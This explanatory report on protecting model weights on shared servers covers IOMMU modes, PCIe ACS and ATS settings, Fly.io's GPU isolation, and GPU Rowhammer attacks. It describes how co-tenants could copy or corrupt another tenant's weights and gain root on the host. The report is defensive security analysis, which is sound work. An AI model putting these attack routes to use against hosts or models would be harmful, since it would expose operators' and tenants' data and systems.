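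If each old mapping covered one 4 KB page, about 1 MB would be exposed at the same time. The researchers discovered the danger by accident when a bug in their own software overwrote a buffer within 10 microseconds of its release and crashed Linux. Deferred mode can leave a buffer exposed a thousand times longer. They did not develop an attack, but other researchers have since built a working exploit that uses the delay in removing old mappings.

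### What strict protection costs

Markuze and colleagues measured the overhead on a 16-core server with a 40-gigabit network card. When all the cores received data, strict mode achieved only about a fifth of the unprotected system's throughput and kept every core fully busy. The cores spent most of their time waiting for the invalidation queue, at roughly 70 microseconds per packet. Deferred mode matched the unprotected system's throughput but used up to 20% more processor time. The tests used a modified Linux that assigned addresses faster than the standard version, so they probably understate the overhead of both modes on standard Linux.

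The penalty was much smaller in other tests. When the server sent large messages, the network card could fetch up to 64 KB at a time, and strict mode eventually reached the full 40 gigabits per second. Strict mode also didn't noticeably lengthen the time for a single message and its reply. It slows a server mainly when the server handles millions of small transfers per second on many cores. Operators relax it because that workload is common in data centers.

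Loading a model can differ from that workload. If the server moved 140 GB in buffers of 2 MB, it would need 70,000 invalidations. Markuze and colleagues measured an average of 0.61 microseconds per invalidation on one core, so these would add about 0.04 seconds to a copy that takes 2.6 seconds. With separate 4 KB buffers, the same copy would need 34 million invalidations and about 21 seconds of processor time. With large buffers, an operator who needs deferred mode for a busy network card may have little reason to use it for the accelerators.

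This estimate leaves out the delay from translations missing from the IOTLB. Markettos and colleagues recorded the addresses that a graphics card used and found small blocks scattered over a wide range of memory. They warn that mapping so many pages would put heavy pressure on the IOTLB, whose size they cite as 64 entries. Their card was running a game and a graphics benchmark, so a model server that reads large contiguous blocks might have fewer misses, particularly with 2 MB or 1 GB pages. Other devices can add to the delay. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) found that competition for the IOMMU made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long, although the tests used a small embedded Arm board.

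Markuze and colleagues proposed a version of Linux that avoids most invalidations by giving each device a permanent set of buffers and copying data between these and the rest of memory. Copying a 1,500-byte packet took 0.11 microseconds, less than a fifth as long as an invalidation. The method also exposes only the bytes the device needs. It reduced throughput by up to 25% compared with no protection, and very large buffers still need ordinary mappings. Three years later, Markettos and colleagues observed that mainstream operating systems had left out many partial defenses, perhaps because adding them would require changing so much existing code.

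In 2016, Linux used deferred mode by default when the IOMMU was on, and the distributions in the 2019 survey left the IOMMU off. These results are too old to show how a particular server behaves today. The kernel's build options set the default, and boot parameters can override it, so two servers with the same kernel version may behave differently. An operator has to check on each host whether translation is active and in which mode.

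### Neighboring data on the same page

Even in strict mode, an IOMMU cannot grant access to less than one page. Many buffers are smaller than a page, so the device can also access any other data the kernel places on the same page. Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues (2021) call this the sub-page vulnerability and conclude that it prevents the IOMMU from fully protecting the kernel.

Thunderclap showed that such pages can contain sensitive data. On a Linux desktop, the driver for a real Intel network card used 2 KB buffers, and the kernel gave the other half of each page to unrelated code. Markettos and colleagues found a table there of the functions the kernel runs when it rewrites network addresses. A malicious card could have changed the table to send copies of traffic elsewhere. They also made their fake card withhold the signal that it had finished with a buffer. Linux left the page mapped,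 and as the kernel reused the rest of it, the card could read unencrypted traffic from a virtual private network (VPN). Faster invalidation would not have helped, because Linux was still waiting for that signal before removing the mapping.

On macOS, the network buffers contained the address of a function that the kernel would later call. The researchers gained full control of the computer by changing that address. Apple's fix, in version 10.12.4, disguised these addresses and moved the settings the attack relied on to where the device could not access them, but the device could still crash the kernel. FreeBSD gave each device its own mappings but had a similar weakness, and its developers replied that malicious devices were outside their threat model.

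These gaps are unlikely to leak much of a large model directly. The weights stay in their own pages for hours, so they rarely share a page with a network buffer or occupy memory that the kernel has just released. The greater danger is that a device takes over the kernel and uses it to read all the weights in host memory and change the IOMMU's settings.

These attacks also need a hostile device attached to the host or virtual machine that holds the weights. A tenant who attacks the kernel of its own virtual machine through its own GPU gains nothing new. Markettos and colleagues treat the separation of virtual machines as a related but distinct problem, and do not show that a device can escape from one virtual machine into another.

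### Harmful data in permitted memory

Even a perfect IOMMU would have to let the device and its driver share some memory, where the device can write misleading data that the driver may act on. *Dynamic Detection of Vulnerable DMA Race Conditions* (Johannesmeyer, Isemann and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem, assuming an ideal IOMMU that can protect individual bytes.

The DMARacer tool watches a running Linux kernel for unsafe uses of memory shared with devices. In one common pattern, the driver stores a value there, such as the address of its next task, and reads it back later without checking whether the device has changed it. DMARacer then follows the value through the kernel to see whether it could, for example, determine where the kernel writes. Its developers ran Linux 6.5.8 with 147 emulated devices, including network adapters, drives and simple graphics cards.

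The researchers found 817 unsafe accesses and 344 operations that a malicious device might exploit. In 312 of these operations, the device could influence the address of a write. Of the 817 unsafe accesses, 576 were timing errors, which the researchers consider mainly a reliability problem and very hard to attack. They also estimate that 9% of the 344 operations are false alarms, and the tool cannot prove that the rest give an attacker a useful degree of control. Results from emulated devices also reveal little about the drivers of data-center accelerators. However, in *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over a host with the IOMMU enabled. They used a compromised NVIDIA GPU to corrupt driver memory that the GPU had permission to write.

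Johannesmeyer and colleagues say many of the flaws will be hard to remove because they are part of how existing drivers and shared kernel functions work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, responded to their findings by saying, "We trust the hardware pretty implicitly". Linux's security team had told the Thunderclap researchers that such attacks were within its threat model but hard to prevent in every use of Linux. An operator should therefore treat the firmware of every device attached to a server that holds model weights as part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to be effective.

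### Requests that avoid the check

The IOMMU's protection also depends on the PCIe switches below it. A device might forge another device's requester ID, and Thunderclap, by Markettos and colleagues, cites an earlier experiment that injected network packets this way. With Address Translation Services (ATS), a device can mark a request as already translated, and Thunderclap used that mark to gain unrestricted access to memory on Linux. A switch may also send a peer-to-peer request straight from one tenant's accelerator to another's, bypassing the IOMMU. The IOMMU cannot block such a request, however the operator configures the page tables.

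## How PCIe switches control traffic between devices

Direct transfers between devices below a PCIe switch can bypass the IOMMU, even by accident. In *IOMMU groups inside and out* (2014), Alex Williamson, a developer of Linux's passthrough software, imagines a virtual machine's network card writing to an address in the machine's own memory. A disk controller that belongs to the host happens to have a BAR at the same address. The switch has no access to the IOMMU's page tables, so it may send the write to the disk controller.

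Access Control Services (ACS) are PCIe settings that decide whether a switch may pass traffic directly between the devices below it.

### Two tenants under one switch

Suppose one switch connects two GPUs to a server. The hypervisor has given GPU A to tenant A and GPU B to tenant B, whose 70 GB model fills most of GPU B's 80 GB of memory. GPU B exposes all 80 GB through a BAR that starts at address 2,048 GB. Tenant A's virtual machine has 64 GB of host memory, which the hypervisor has mapped for GPU A at addresses 0 to 64 GB.

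Without ACS, tenant A can tell GPU A to read from address 2,060 GB. This address lies in the range of GPU B's port, so the switch sends the request to GPU B, which returns part of the model. GPU A's page table has no entry for 2,060 GB, but this does not block the read because neither the request nor the reply passes through the IOMMU. At 54 GB per second, copying the whole model would take about 1.3 seconds. Tenant A could also change the weights by sending writes.

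Tenant A would first have to find the BAR's address, since a hypervisor does not normally show a virtual machine the real addresses of other tenants' devices. But an 80 GB address range is easier to hit by guessing than a small one, so a GPU that exposed only a small part of its memory through the BAR would be less vulnerable.

If the operator turns on request redirection at GPU A's port, the switch sends the same request up to the root complex, even though the address belongs to GPU B. The IOMMU finds no mapping for the address 2,060 GB in GPU A's page table and blocks the read.

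Redirection still allows legitimate transfers, but they take a longer route. If both GPUs belonged to tenant A, the hypervisor could map GPU B's BAR for GPU A. The IOMMU would then translate the address, and the root complex would send the request back down through the switch to GPU B.

### The seven ACS controls

Software can turn each ACS control on or off separately at each port. The seven basic controls are source validation, translation blocking, request redirect, completion redirect, upstream forwarding, egress control and direct translated peer-to-peer.

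With source validation, a port checks the requester ID on each request from the devices below it and rejects the request if the ID's bus number does not belong to the port's branch of the tree. This prevents GPU A from using GPU B's ID to access GPU B's IOMMU mappings. Because the port checks only the bus number, it cannot distinguish between parts of one device that share that number.

Request redirect, the control from the example, sends requests between neighboring devices up to the root complex. Completion redirect does the same for the replies and keeps them in the right order relative to the redirected requests.

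Upstream forwarding matters when a redirected request has to pass through a second switch. If both GPUs are below the lower switch, that switch sends GPU A's request up to a port on the upper switch. The request's target address is within that port's range, because the port leads back down to both GPUs. With upstream forwarding on, the port sends the request toward the root complex anyway.

Linux considers a switch port isolated only if these four controls are on, according to *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* (2025), a set of proposed kernel changes by NVIDIA engineer Jason Gunthorpe. But if a port supports ACS and does not list one of the four controls, Linux assumes that the hardware always provides that protection. Gunthorpe writes that kernel developers expect to add exceptions for hardware that doesn't provide it.

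Egress control is more selective because it gives each port a list of the other ports to which it may not send requests directly. This would suit a shared server well, since an operator could let one tenant's four GPUs exchange data through the switch while blocking direct requests between them and another tenant's four. However, Gunthorpe notes that Linux has no way to turn egress control on. The Broadcom PCIe 5.0 switch in the example output of NVIDIA's *Appendix* on ATS and ACS configuration does not support it.

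Translation blocking and direct translated peer-to-peer apply to requests that a device has marked as already translated. They make sense only together with Address Translation Services.

Request redirect may not cover a switch port's own small memory region, if it has one, because the PCIe specification left that choice to manufacturers. PCIe 5.0 added controls for this region. According to Gunthorpe, existing Linux kernels set these controls to zero, so a new switch could lose some isolation under an older kernel. He proposed turning them on and strongly encouraged maintainers to add the change to older kernels.

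### IOMMU groups

Linux uses the ACS settings to sort devices into IOMMU groups. A group is the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from all other devices. Two devices belong in the same group if the IOMMU cannot distinguish their requests, which can happen when an older type of bridge gives them the same requester ID. They also belong together if one can reach the other without going through the IOMMU. A switch without ACS puts everything below it into one group, even if switches further down have ACS.

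VFIO, the part of Linux that handles passthrough, assigns devices by group. When a tenant receives one device, the host must stop using every other device in the group, apart from bridges and switch ports. The tenant does not have to receive those other devices, but nobody else can use them. If two GPUs are in one group, the operator must therefore give both to the same tenant or leave one idle. Assigning them to different tenants would recreate the first case in the example, where both page tables are correct but traffic between the GPUs bypasses them.

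The groups are based on the information Linux has about the hardware, which may be incomplete. A reader of Williamson's article had two similar Dell servers, one running Red Hat's Linux and the other Ubuntu. Red Hat's version put the two ports of an Intel network card in separate groups, while Ubuntu put them together. Williamson replied that Red Hat had confirmed with Intel that the ports were isolated and had added an exception to the kernel. Ubuntu's kernel lacked that exception, so it kept the ports in one group even though separating them was safe.

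The opposite mistake, putting devices in separate groups when one can still reach the other directly, is more dangerous. Gunthorpe found that Linux could do this to two devices below one switch when ACS was off at one or both of their ports. ACS at a port controls where the device below may send requests, but not which requests that device may receive. If ACS is on at GPU B's port but off at GPU A's, GPU A can still reach GPU B directly, so the safety of tenant B's weights depends on the setting at tenant A's port. Gunthorpe calls the error a security bug and suggests that it went unnoticed because administrators rarely turn ACS off for selected devices.

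Some administrators deliberately create the same error with an unofficial kernel patch that makes Linux report isolation the hardware has not confirmed. This splits large groups into smaller ones. Williamson acknowledges that the patch often appears to work, but warns that misdirected requests may be too rare to trace to it. Red Hat's *IOMMU Strategies and Use Cases* calls the resulting setup unsupportable for much the same reason. The patch is riskier on a cluster with hostile tenants, because an attacker can look for an address that normal traffic would almost never use.

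A faulty update in 2026 caused Linux to make groups too large. Sadhasivam (2026) explains in *Revert "PCI: Enable ACS after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms"* that, on some older kernels, the update turned on ACS only after Linux had formed the groups. In an April 2026 report of the fault, an administrator describes a system that went from about 90 groups to about 60. A virtual machine then failed to start because its storage controller shared a group with devices that the host was still using. The fault didn't expose anyone's memory.

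Groups can also become outdated. Shrivastava (2026), in *Inherit ACS flags in incoming preserved devices*, raises the case of a kernel that hands its groups to a new kernel without a full restart. If a switch has lost its redirect setting in the meantime, the new kernel would treat devices as isolated when they are not. In the same exchange, Gunthorpe points out that a device can ignore its ACS settings, but does not think kernel developers should worry about hostile devices in this area. That is reasonable for a switch that the operator bought and controls, but it makes the switch and its firmware part of the trusted computing base.

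### Requests marked as translated

Address Translation Services (ATS) let a device obtain translations from the IOMMU in advance and store them. Suppose tenant B also has a network card below the same switch and wants it to send data from GPU B to another server. In tenant B's virtual machine, the data is at address 100 GB. The hypervisor has mapped this address to 2,060 GB, which lies in GPU B's BAR. The transfer then works as follows:

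1. The card asks the IOMMU to translate 100 GB.
2. The IOMMU finds the address in the card's page table and returns 2,060 GB, along with the permissions.
3. The card stores this translation in its own cache.
4. The card sends a read request for 2,060 GB and marks it as translated. If direct translated peer-to-peer is on, the switch sends the request straight to GPU B. It still redirects unmarked requests to the root complex.
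5. When the hypervisor removes the mapping, the IOMMU tells the card to delete its copy and waits for the card to confirm.

The IOMMU accepts a request marked as already translated without translating it again. It cannot easily check the address, because the page table is organized by I/O virtual address and the request contains a physical one. A second lookup would also bring back the delay that Address Translation Services (ATS) is meant to avoid.

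A card with altered firmware could skip the first three steps, invent a physical address and mark the request as translated. If the request went through the root complex, it could reach any part of host memory, as the Thunderclap experiment showed on Linux. If the switch delivered it directly, it could reach the exposed memory of another tenant's GPU. The card could also report that it had deleted a translation but keep using it.

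Tenants cannot do this just by writing their own driver, because a driver normally gives the card I/O virtual addresses, and the card's hardware and firmware decide which requests to mark. An attacker would have to change the firmware or find a flaw in it. ATS therefore makes the separation between tenants depend on the firmware of every device that uses ATS.

ACS translation blocking stops forged translated requests by making the port reject every memory request that carries an ATS mark. This includes the device's initial request for a translation, so the device can no longer use ATS. The IOMMU can also refuse translated requests from a particular device, but only those that reach it. Turning off direct translated peer-to-peer is not enough, because the switch would then redirect a forged request to the root complex, where an IOMMU that allows ATS for that device would accept it.

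With Gunthorpe's patches, Linux turns on translation blocking for devices it considers external or untrusted, and for all devices if the administrator has disabled ATS on the whole machine. A GPU or network card in an internal slot would not normally count as external, so an operator who wants translation blocking for that device has to turn it on explicitly.

### Why operators turn ACS off

Redirection can slow a model that runs on several GPUs. These GPUs exchange data through a communication library such as NVIDIA's NCCL, which uses direct transfers where possible. Between servers, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without copying the data through host memory. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* warns that redirecting this traffic to the root complex can greatly reduce performance or make a program hang. It tells administrators to disable ACS on the PCIe switches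 in bare-metal servers. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives similar advice.

Virtual machines need ACS, so NVIDIA recommends turning on ATS in their network cards instead of turning ACS off. In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, Liang Yan measured both approaches with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and a ConnectX-7 network card below one switch. Bare metal reached about 85 gigabits per second with ACS on and 390 with it off. A virtual machine reached 85 gigabits per second without ATS and 390 with it. Sending 140 GB would take about 13 seconds at the lower speed and 3 seconds at the higher one.

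These results come from presentation slides with little detail about the method. A second table on the same slide gives 120 gigabits per second instead of 390 for bare metal without ACS, and Yan does not explain the difference. The size of the penalty may therefore depend heavily on the server. Yan also measured about 250 gigabits per second when the GPU and the card were not below the same switch, so a route through the processor can be faster than 85 gigabits per second.

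Turning ACS off did not speed up transfers in Yan's virtual machine, which stayed at 85 gigabits per second, probably because the network card was using the virtual machine's addresses. The switch could not match these to the GPU's BAR, so it still sent the requests up to the IOMMU. An operator who disabled ACS here would lose the separation between tenants without making transfers faster.

More recent results suggest that a virtual machine can be nearly as fast as bare metal. Nutanix, which sells virtualization software, reported in 2026 that virtual machines with ATS and suitable ACS settings reached over 99% of bare-metal bandwidth for GPUDirect RDMA. The company tested its own product on NVIDIA DGX B200 servers and gave all eight GPUs to one virtual machine, so the test does not show whether the settings would isolate two tenants on the same server.

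Operators have to choose between speed, separation and independence from device firmware. With ACS redirection and translation blocking, the IOMMU checks every request, but transfers between devices are slow. With ACS off, transfers are fast, but devices below the same switch can reach each other. ATS with direct translated peer-to-peer is fast and separates tenants as long as no device falsely marks its requests as already translated. The slower option is safer for a server that holds valuable weights next to an untrusted tenant's passthrough device. It may cause little slowdown when serving a model that fits on one GPU or on GPUs that communicate over NVLink.

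NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* requires a specific mix of ACS settings on servers that combine Grace processors, Blackwell GPUs and ConnectX-8 network cards, so the usual rule of turning ACS off on bare-metal servers no longer applies to all NVIDIA hardware. It also tells administrators to remove an older software package that forces ACS off. The table compares these settings with NVIDIA's settings for virtual machines and the four controls that Linux requires for isolation.

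| Control | Linux requires for isolation | Virtual machines | Grace Blackwell bare metal, GPU port | Grace Blackwell bare metal, network card port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Yes | On | On | On |
| Translation blocking | No | Off | Not specified | Not specified |
| Request redirect | Yes | On | On | Off |
| Completion redirect | Yes | On | Off | On |
| Upstream forwarding | Yes | On | On | On |
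| Egress control | No | Off | Not specified | Not specified |
| Direct translated peer-to-peer | No | On | Not specified | Not specified |

On the Grace Blackwell servers, the network card's requests and the GPU's replies can travel directly between the two devices. The GPU's own requests still go up to the root complex. Neither port passes Linux's test for isolation. This is acceptable if one tenant has the whole server, but an operator who later divides the server between virtual machines has to change the settings.

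NVIDIA notes that the ACS settings for virtual machines do not survive a restart, so the host has to apply them again each time. The example switch in NVIDIA's instructions supports six of the seven ACS controls, all of which are off before configuration. ATS is also off by default on NVIDIA's network cards, and turning it on requires restarting the host, not just the virtual machine. An operator should read the ACS settings back from the switches after every restart and before assigning devices to tenants.

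### Fly.io's GPU service

Fly.io, a cloud company that runs customers' containers in virtual machines on its own servers, had to make these choices when it began renting out GPUs. The company wrote in *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (2025) that "GPUs terrified our security team" because they make direct memory transfers in several directions, including to one another, while running code the customer controls.

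Fly.io gave each GPU virtual machine a whole GPU by passthrough. Its usual hypervisor, Firecracker, did not support passthrough, so it used Intel's Cloud Hypervisor for these machines. It also protected its other customers by keeping GPU customers on separate servers. GPU customers could still share a server with each other, so the PCIe switches and the IOMMU had to keep them apart. Fly.io paid two security firms, Atredis and Tetrel, to assess the design.

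NVIDIA had suggested that Fly.io use a conventional hypervisor or take a faster route, a standard cluster in which GPU customers would share one Linux kernel. Fly.io rejected the shared kernel, and it ruled out conventional hypervisors because it wanted virtual machines that start in milliseconds. It then spent months trying and failing to make NVIDIA's drivers divide GPUs between its virtual machines. MIG did not solve the problem because, as far as Fly.io could tell, it identified each instance to the host's driver but did not present it as a separate PCIe device.

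The dedicated servers were used far less than Fly.io's ordinary ones, which made them less cost-effective. Fly.io concluded that the service's sales were disappointing because most software developers wanted to call a finished language model over the internet, not rent a GPU. The company does not blame security for the sales, but security did delay the project, and the failure to divide GPUs kept Fly.io from offering a cheaper product. The case shows that passthrough on dedicated servers is feasible for a small provider. It offers little evidence about whether the isolation would withstand a determined attacker, because the post does not give the assessors' findings.

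In the abstract for his talk *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (2025), Matthew Braun, the company's director of security, also describes NVIDIA's virtualization technologies as unsuitable and lists PCIe threats and their mitigations among his topics. A third-party summary of the talk, apparently machine-written, adds that the work covered ACS and ATS settings and that Fly.io discovered unauthorized NVLink cables that data-center technicians had installed. If that is accurate, the cables could have connected GPUs that the company meant to keep apart, and no ACS setting would have helped, because NVLink traffic does not pass through the PCIe switches.

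## Attacks that begin on a shared GPU and use permitted memory access

The IOMMU and the PCIe switches separate devices, so they cannot separate two programs on the same GPU. Both programs' requests reach the IOMMU from the same device, and a program that reads only the GPU's own memory sends no requests over PCIe. The GPU itself has to keep the programs apart. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an ordinary program can break this separation on some NVIDIA cards by repeatedly accessing memory it has permission to use.

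### GPU page tables

NVIDIA GPUs keep programs out of each other's memory with page tables, which work much like the IOMMU's. Each program has its own table, whose entries also indicate whether a page is in GPU memory or host memory. A co-tenant's program normally cannot read the weights because its table has no entry for the memory that holds them.

The GPU driver, which runs in the host's kernel, creates these tables but stores them in GPU memory, on the same chips as the tenants' data. Programs have no entries for the pages that contain the tables, so they cannot edit the tables with ordinary writes. But if an entry changes by some other means, the GPU uses the new value.

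Suppose an entry in a co-tenant's page table points to a page at 10 GB, and another tenant's weights are at 14 GB. In binary, these addresses differ by a single bit, the one worth 4 GB. If that bit changed from 0 to 1, the co-tenant's program would read part of the weights when it accessed what used to be its own page. If the altered entry instead pointed to a page containing part of the co-tenant's own page table, the program could write new entries and reach any page on the GPU.

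### Rowhammer and GPUHammer

Rowhammer can cause such a change. A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read data, the chip activates a whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows next to it. Thousands of activations in quick succession can drain enough charge from a neighboring row to flip a bit there. The attacker's program accesses only its own memory, but the flipped bit may belong to another tenant or to a page table.

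Memory chips refresh the charge in every row at least every 16 or 32 milliseconds, so an attacker has to flip the bit before the next refresh. Many chips also monitor for rows that are activated unusually often and refresh the neighboring rows early. Attackers get around this by also activating decoy rows, which overload the chip's small tracking table.

Researchers first described Rowhammer in processor memory in 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use it to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as processor memory, which limits how quickly one thread can activate a row. They therefore spread the accesses over many parallel threads, which activated rows at about five times the rate of a single thread.

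They attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that some cloud companies also rent out. They flipped eight bits across four banks, which are blocks of rows that the chip operates separately. They assumed that several users take turns on one GPU and that error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC uses extra stored bits to detect and repair memory errors.

One flipped bit can ruin a model. In FP16, a common 2-byte number format, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, which turns 0.5 into 32,768. In the GPUHammer experiments, a single flip reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80%. The attacker could damage the weights but not read them, and the victim's data had to be in one of the few vulnerable memory locations. The attack took place entirely within GPU memory, so an IOMMU could not have stopped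 it.

### From page tables to the weights

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used Rowhammer to alter GPU page tables. The first two came from separate research groups, and GPUBreach came from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer. All three could take over the host as well as the GPU. According to the Toronto group's later GPUThor paper, GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host with the IOMMU disabled. With it disabled, an altered page-table entry could direct the GPU to any address in host memory.

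GPUBreach also worked with the IOMMU enabled. Lin and colleagues tested an A6000 with ECC off, in a machine running Ubuntu 22.04. They found that NVIDIA's driver first stores page tables well away from user data, but once that region is full, it puts new ones in the memory pool used for user data. By filling GPU memory and timing later requests, an ordinary program could tell when the driver created a new set of tables and influence where it put them. The attacker could therefore place page tables next to rows it could hammer.

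The researchers found 34 bit flips in six banks, and nine of the flips were in positions useful for the attack. The search took about three hours per useful flip. Once they knew a suitable location, they gained access to all of GPU memory in 17 seconds on average.

They first used this access to steal encryption keys from a program built on cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, but copying all the memory took over ten seconds, so the attacker had to predict which pages would contain the key and read them at the right moment. The attack recovered the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 runs.

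Model weights are an easier target because they stay in place while the model is running. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report copying weights from a long-running language-model server. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters from four families, and a complete copy took about a minute and a half.

They used the copied data only to identify the model family, by comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros. Every fine-tuned model matched its own family most closely, although the Mistral models also resembled Llama 2. The researchers left rebuilding a working model for future work, so the experiment does not test Jain and colleagues' claim that raw bytes are enough to reconstruct one. It does show that a co-tenant on this card could obtain the bytes.

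An attacker with write access could also sabotage a model without altering its weights, so a check of the weights alone would not detect the attack. GPU memory also contains program code, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which performs much of a model's arithmetic. Changing a single instruction in that code reduced the accuracy of all five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80% to about 0.1%, while running time changed by less than 7%.

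### From the GPU to the host

GPUBreach took over the host using only memory access that the IOMMU permits. The driver keeps message queues and other shared buffers in host memory, and the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to them. Normally only the GPU's management processor and memory management unit write to these buffers, and the driver used many of the values without checking them.

Once the attacker's program controlled the GPU's page tables, it could write to these buffers too. It replaced a genuine message with false values, causing the driver to write past the end of one of its own buffers. This overwrote kernel memory that the GPU could not reach directly, and the program then gained root access to the host. Thunderclap had attacked operating systems through permitted memory using a purpose-built device, but GPUBreach needed only an ordinary program on an unmodified card.

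Lin and colleagues inspected the driver's code and found dozens of places where it relied on unchecked values from the GPU. The attack on the host worked on driver versions ranging from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card when the researchers simulated the bit flips. The driver's weakness therefore extends beyond cards with vulnerable memory, and an attacker who took control of a GPU by another method could exploit it too. The attack assumes that the program can learn certain kernel addresses through other known leaks.

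The table shows the settings in which the researchers expect GPUBreach to work.

| Setting | When off | When on |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Works | Does not work |
| Unified virtual memory | Does not work | Works |
| IOMMU | Works | Works |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Works | Works |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Works | Unknown |
| GPU confidential computing | Works | Unknown |

Unified virtual memory lets the processor and GPU share one range of addresses, and the driver moves pages between them as needed. NVIDIA GPUs have supported it since the Pascal generation of 2016. According to the paper's text, GPUBreach needs this feature to control where page tables go, although the original table has its two entries the other way around. Some virtual GPU setups disable the feature, including those in which several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, so GPUBreach does not apply to them.

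### GPUThor and error correction

Turning on ECC stopped GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, and NVIDIA recommended it in July 2025 as the main defense. On these cards, each 16 bytes of data appears to have one extra byte of check bits. The hardware can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, and the hardware then changes a fourth bit and passes on the wrong data without a warning.

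The earlier attacks flipped too few bits for two or three to fall in the same group. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped enough by activating the rows next to the target more often than the decoys, which earlier GPU attacks had effectively treated the same way. Each hammered row next to the target received 6.6 times as many activations as in GPUHammer. With ECC off, *GPUThor* reports about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per GB on four cards. The strongest comparable attack on CPU memory has produced up to 550,000.

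| Attack | Cards compared | Flips per GB with ECC off | IOMMU setting when the attack took over the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Did not attack the host |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | On |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Off |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | On or off, depending on the error |

In tests on the same cards, GPUThor found between 143 and 2,602 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times exaggerates the improvement because it compares GPUThor on the very vulnerable A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. GPUThor cut the time for a complete takeover of an A6000 host with ECC off from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

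Reports disagree about what GPUThor achieved with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* claims that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC enabled. The paper reports this only for the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web also says that 387 double-bit errors occurred with ECC on, but the researchers counted them across the four cards with ECC off. The A5000 had 306 of these errors and the only two triple-bit errors in that test.

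With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one silent triple-bit error. A detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The attacker could trigger such an error about once an hour, enough to repeatedly interrupt a model server.

Lin and colleagues gained root access in two ways. The silent error let the attacker's program keep running with an altered page table, so GPUBreach's method worked even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the driver took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, and the GPU could still use the altered entry during that time. That was too short for GPUBreach's method but long enough to change the program's privileges directly in host memory if the IOMMU was off, a setting the researchers describe as common on Ubuntu. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this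 second attack.

ECC therefore does not reliably prevent a takeover, but it makes one much harder. Finding usable errors without triggering detection took about four days, versus less than a minute with ECC off. The silent route also relied on a single error on one card. The attacker's program had the GPU to itself, which made it easier to predict where the driver would put page tables. Nobody has yet shown a program stealing another tenant's weights from a shared GPU with ECC on, although root access to the host would put any weights in its memory at risk.

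### Which systems are vulnerable

All the confirmed bit flips in this series occurred on NVIDIA Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory. None of these attacks has flipped a bit in HBM, the memory used in large data-center accelerators. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one HBM card, the A30, and found no flips. They also found none on several newer cards or on the A10, an Ampere card with GDDR6.

These negative results are limited evidence that the cards are safe, because the researchers tested only 1 GB of memory on each and used patterns designed for a different chip's defenses. HBM can also be vulnerable, since laboratory tests cited in *GPUHammer* flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations. The vulnerable GDDR6 cards needed at least 12,300 to 15,800.

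The Next Web raises the possibility that GPUThor could work on the A100, a widely used HBM accelerator. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which protects other tenants from crashes. But its ECC is of the same general type, so according to the paper, a triple-bit error could pass unnoticed if an attacker managed to cause one. Newer HBM3 memory has another layer of error correction inside the chip, which may make such errors rarer but does not rule them out.

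GPUBreach's route to the host is most dangerous where tenants use containers, because containers share the host's GPU driver. With whole-GPU passthrough, the attacker would corrupt only the driver in its own virtual machine, and no other tenant would be using the GPU at the same time, although an earlier one may have left data behind. No attack in the Toronto experiments escaped from a virtual machine or crossed from one MIG instance to another.

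### NVIDIA's guidance and longer-term fixes

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now recommends enabling ECC and the IOMMU together, and using data-center products where stronger assurance is necessary. NVIDIA also advises operators to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how they share GPUs. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

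According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a correctly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the path to the host. The GPUThor results support only the weaker claim, that the IOMMU limits this path. It blocked the route that used detected errors, which made up nearly all the errors found with ECC on, but it did not block the silent-error route. It also does not protect weights in GPU memory. Enabling both ECC and the IOMMU makes an attack much less likely, but an operator cannot rely on them to isolate hostile tenants from each other.

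Some clouds may not follow even the older advice to enable ECC. Lin and colleagues found two providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. On GDDR cards, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

Monitoring can reveal an attack in progress, since hammering a card that has ECC enabled produces many corrected errors. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for these errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped increasing. The GPU replaces a faulty row only after it detects an uncorrectable error, so a silent error does not appear in the record of replaced rows.

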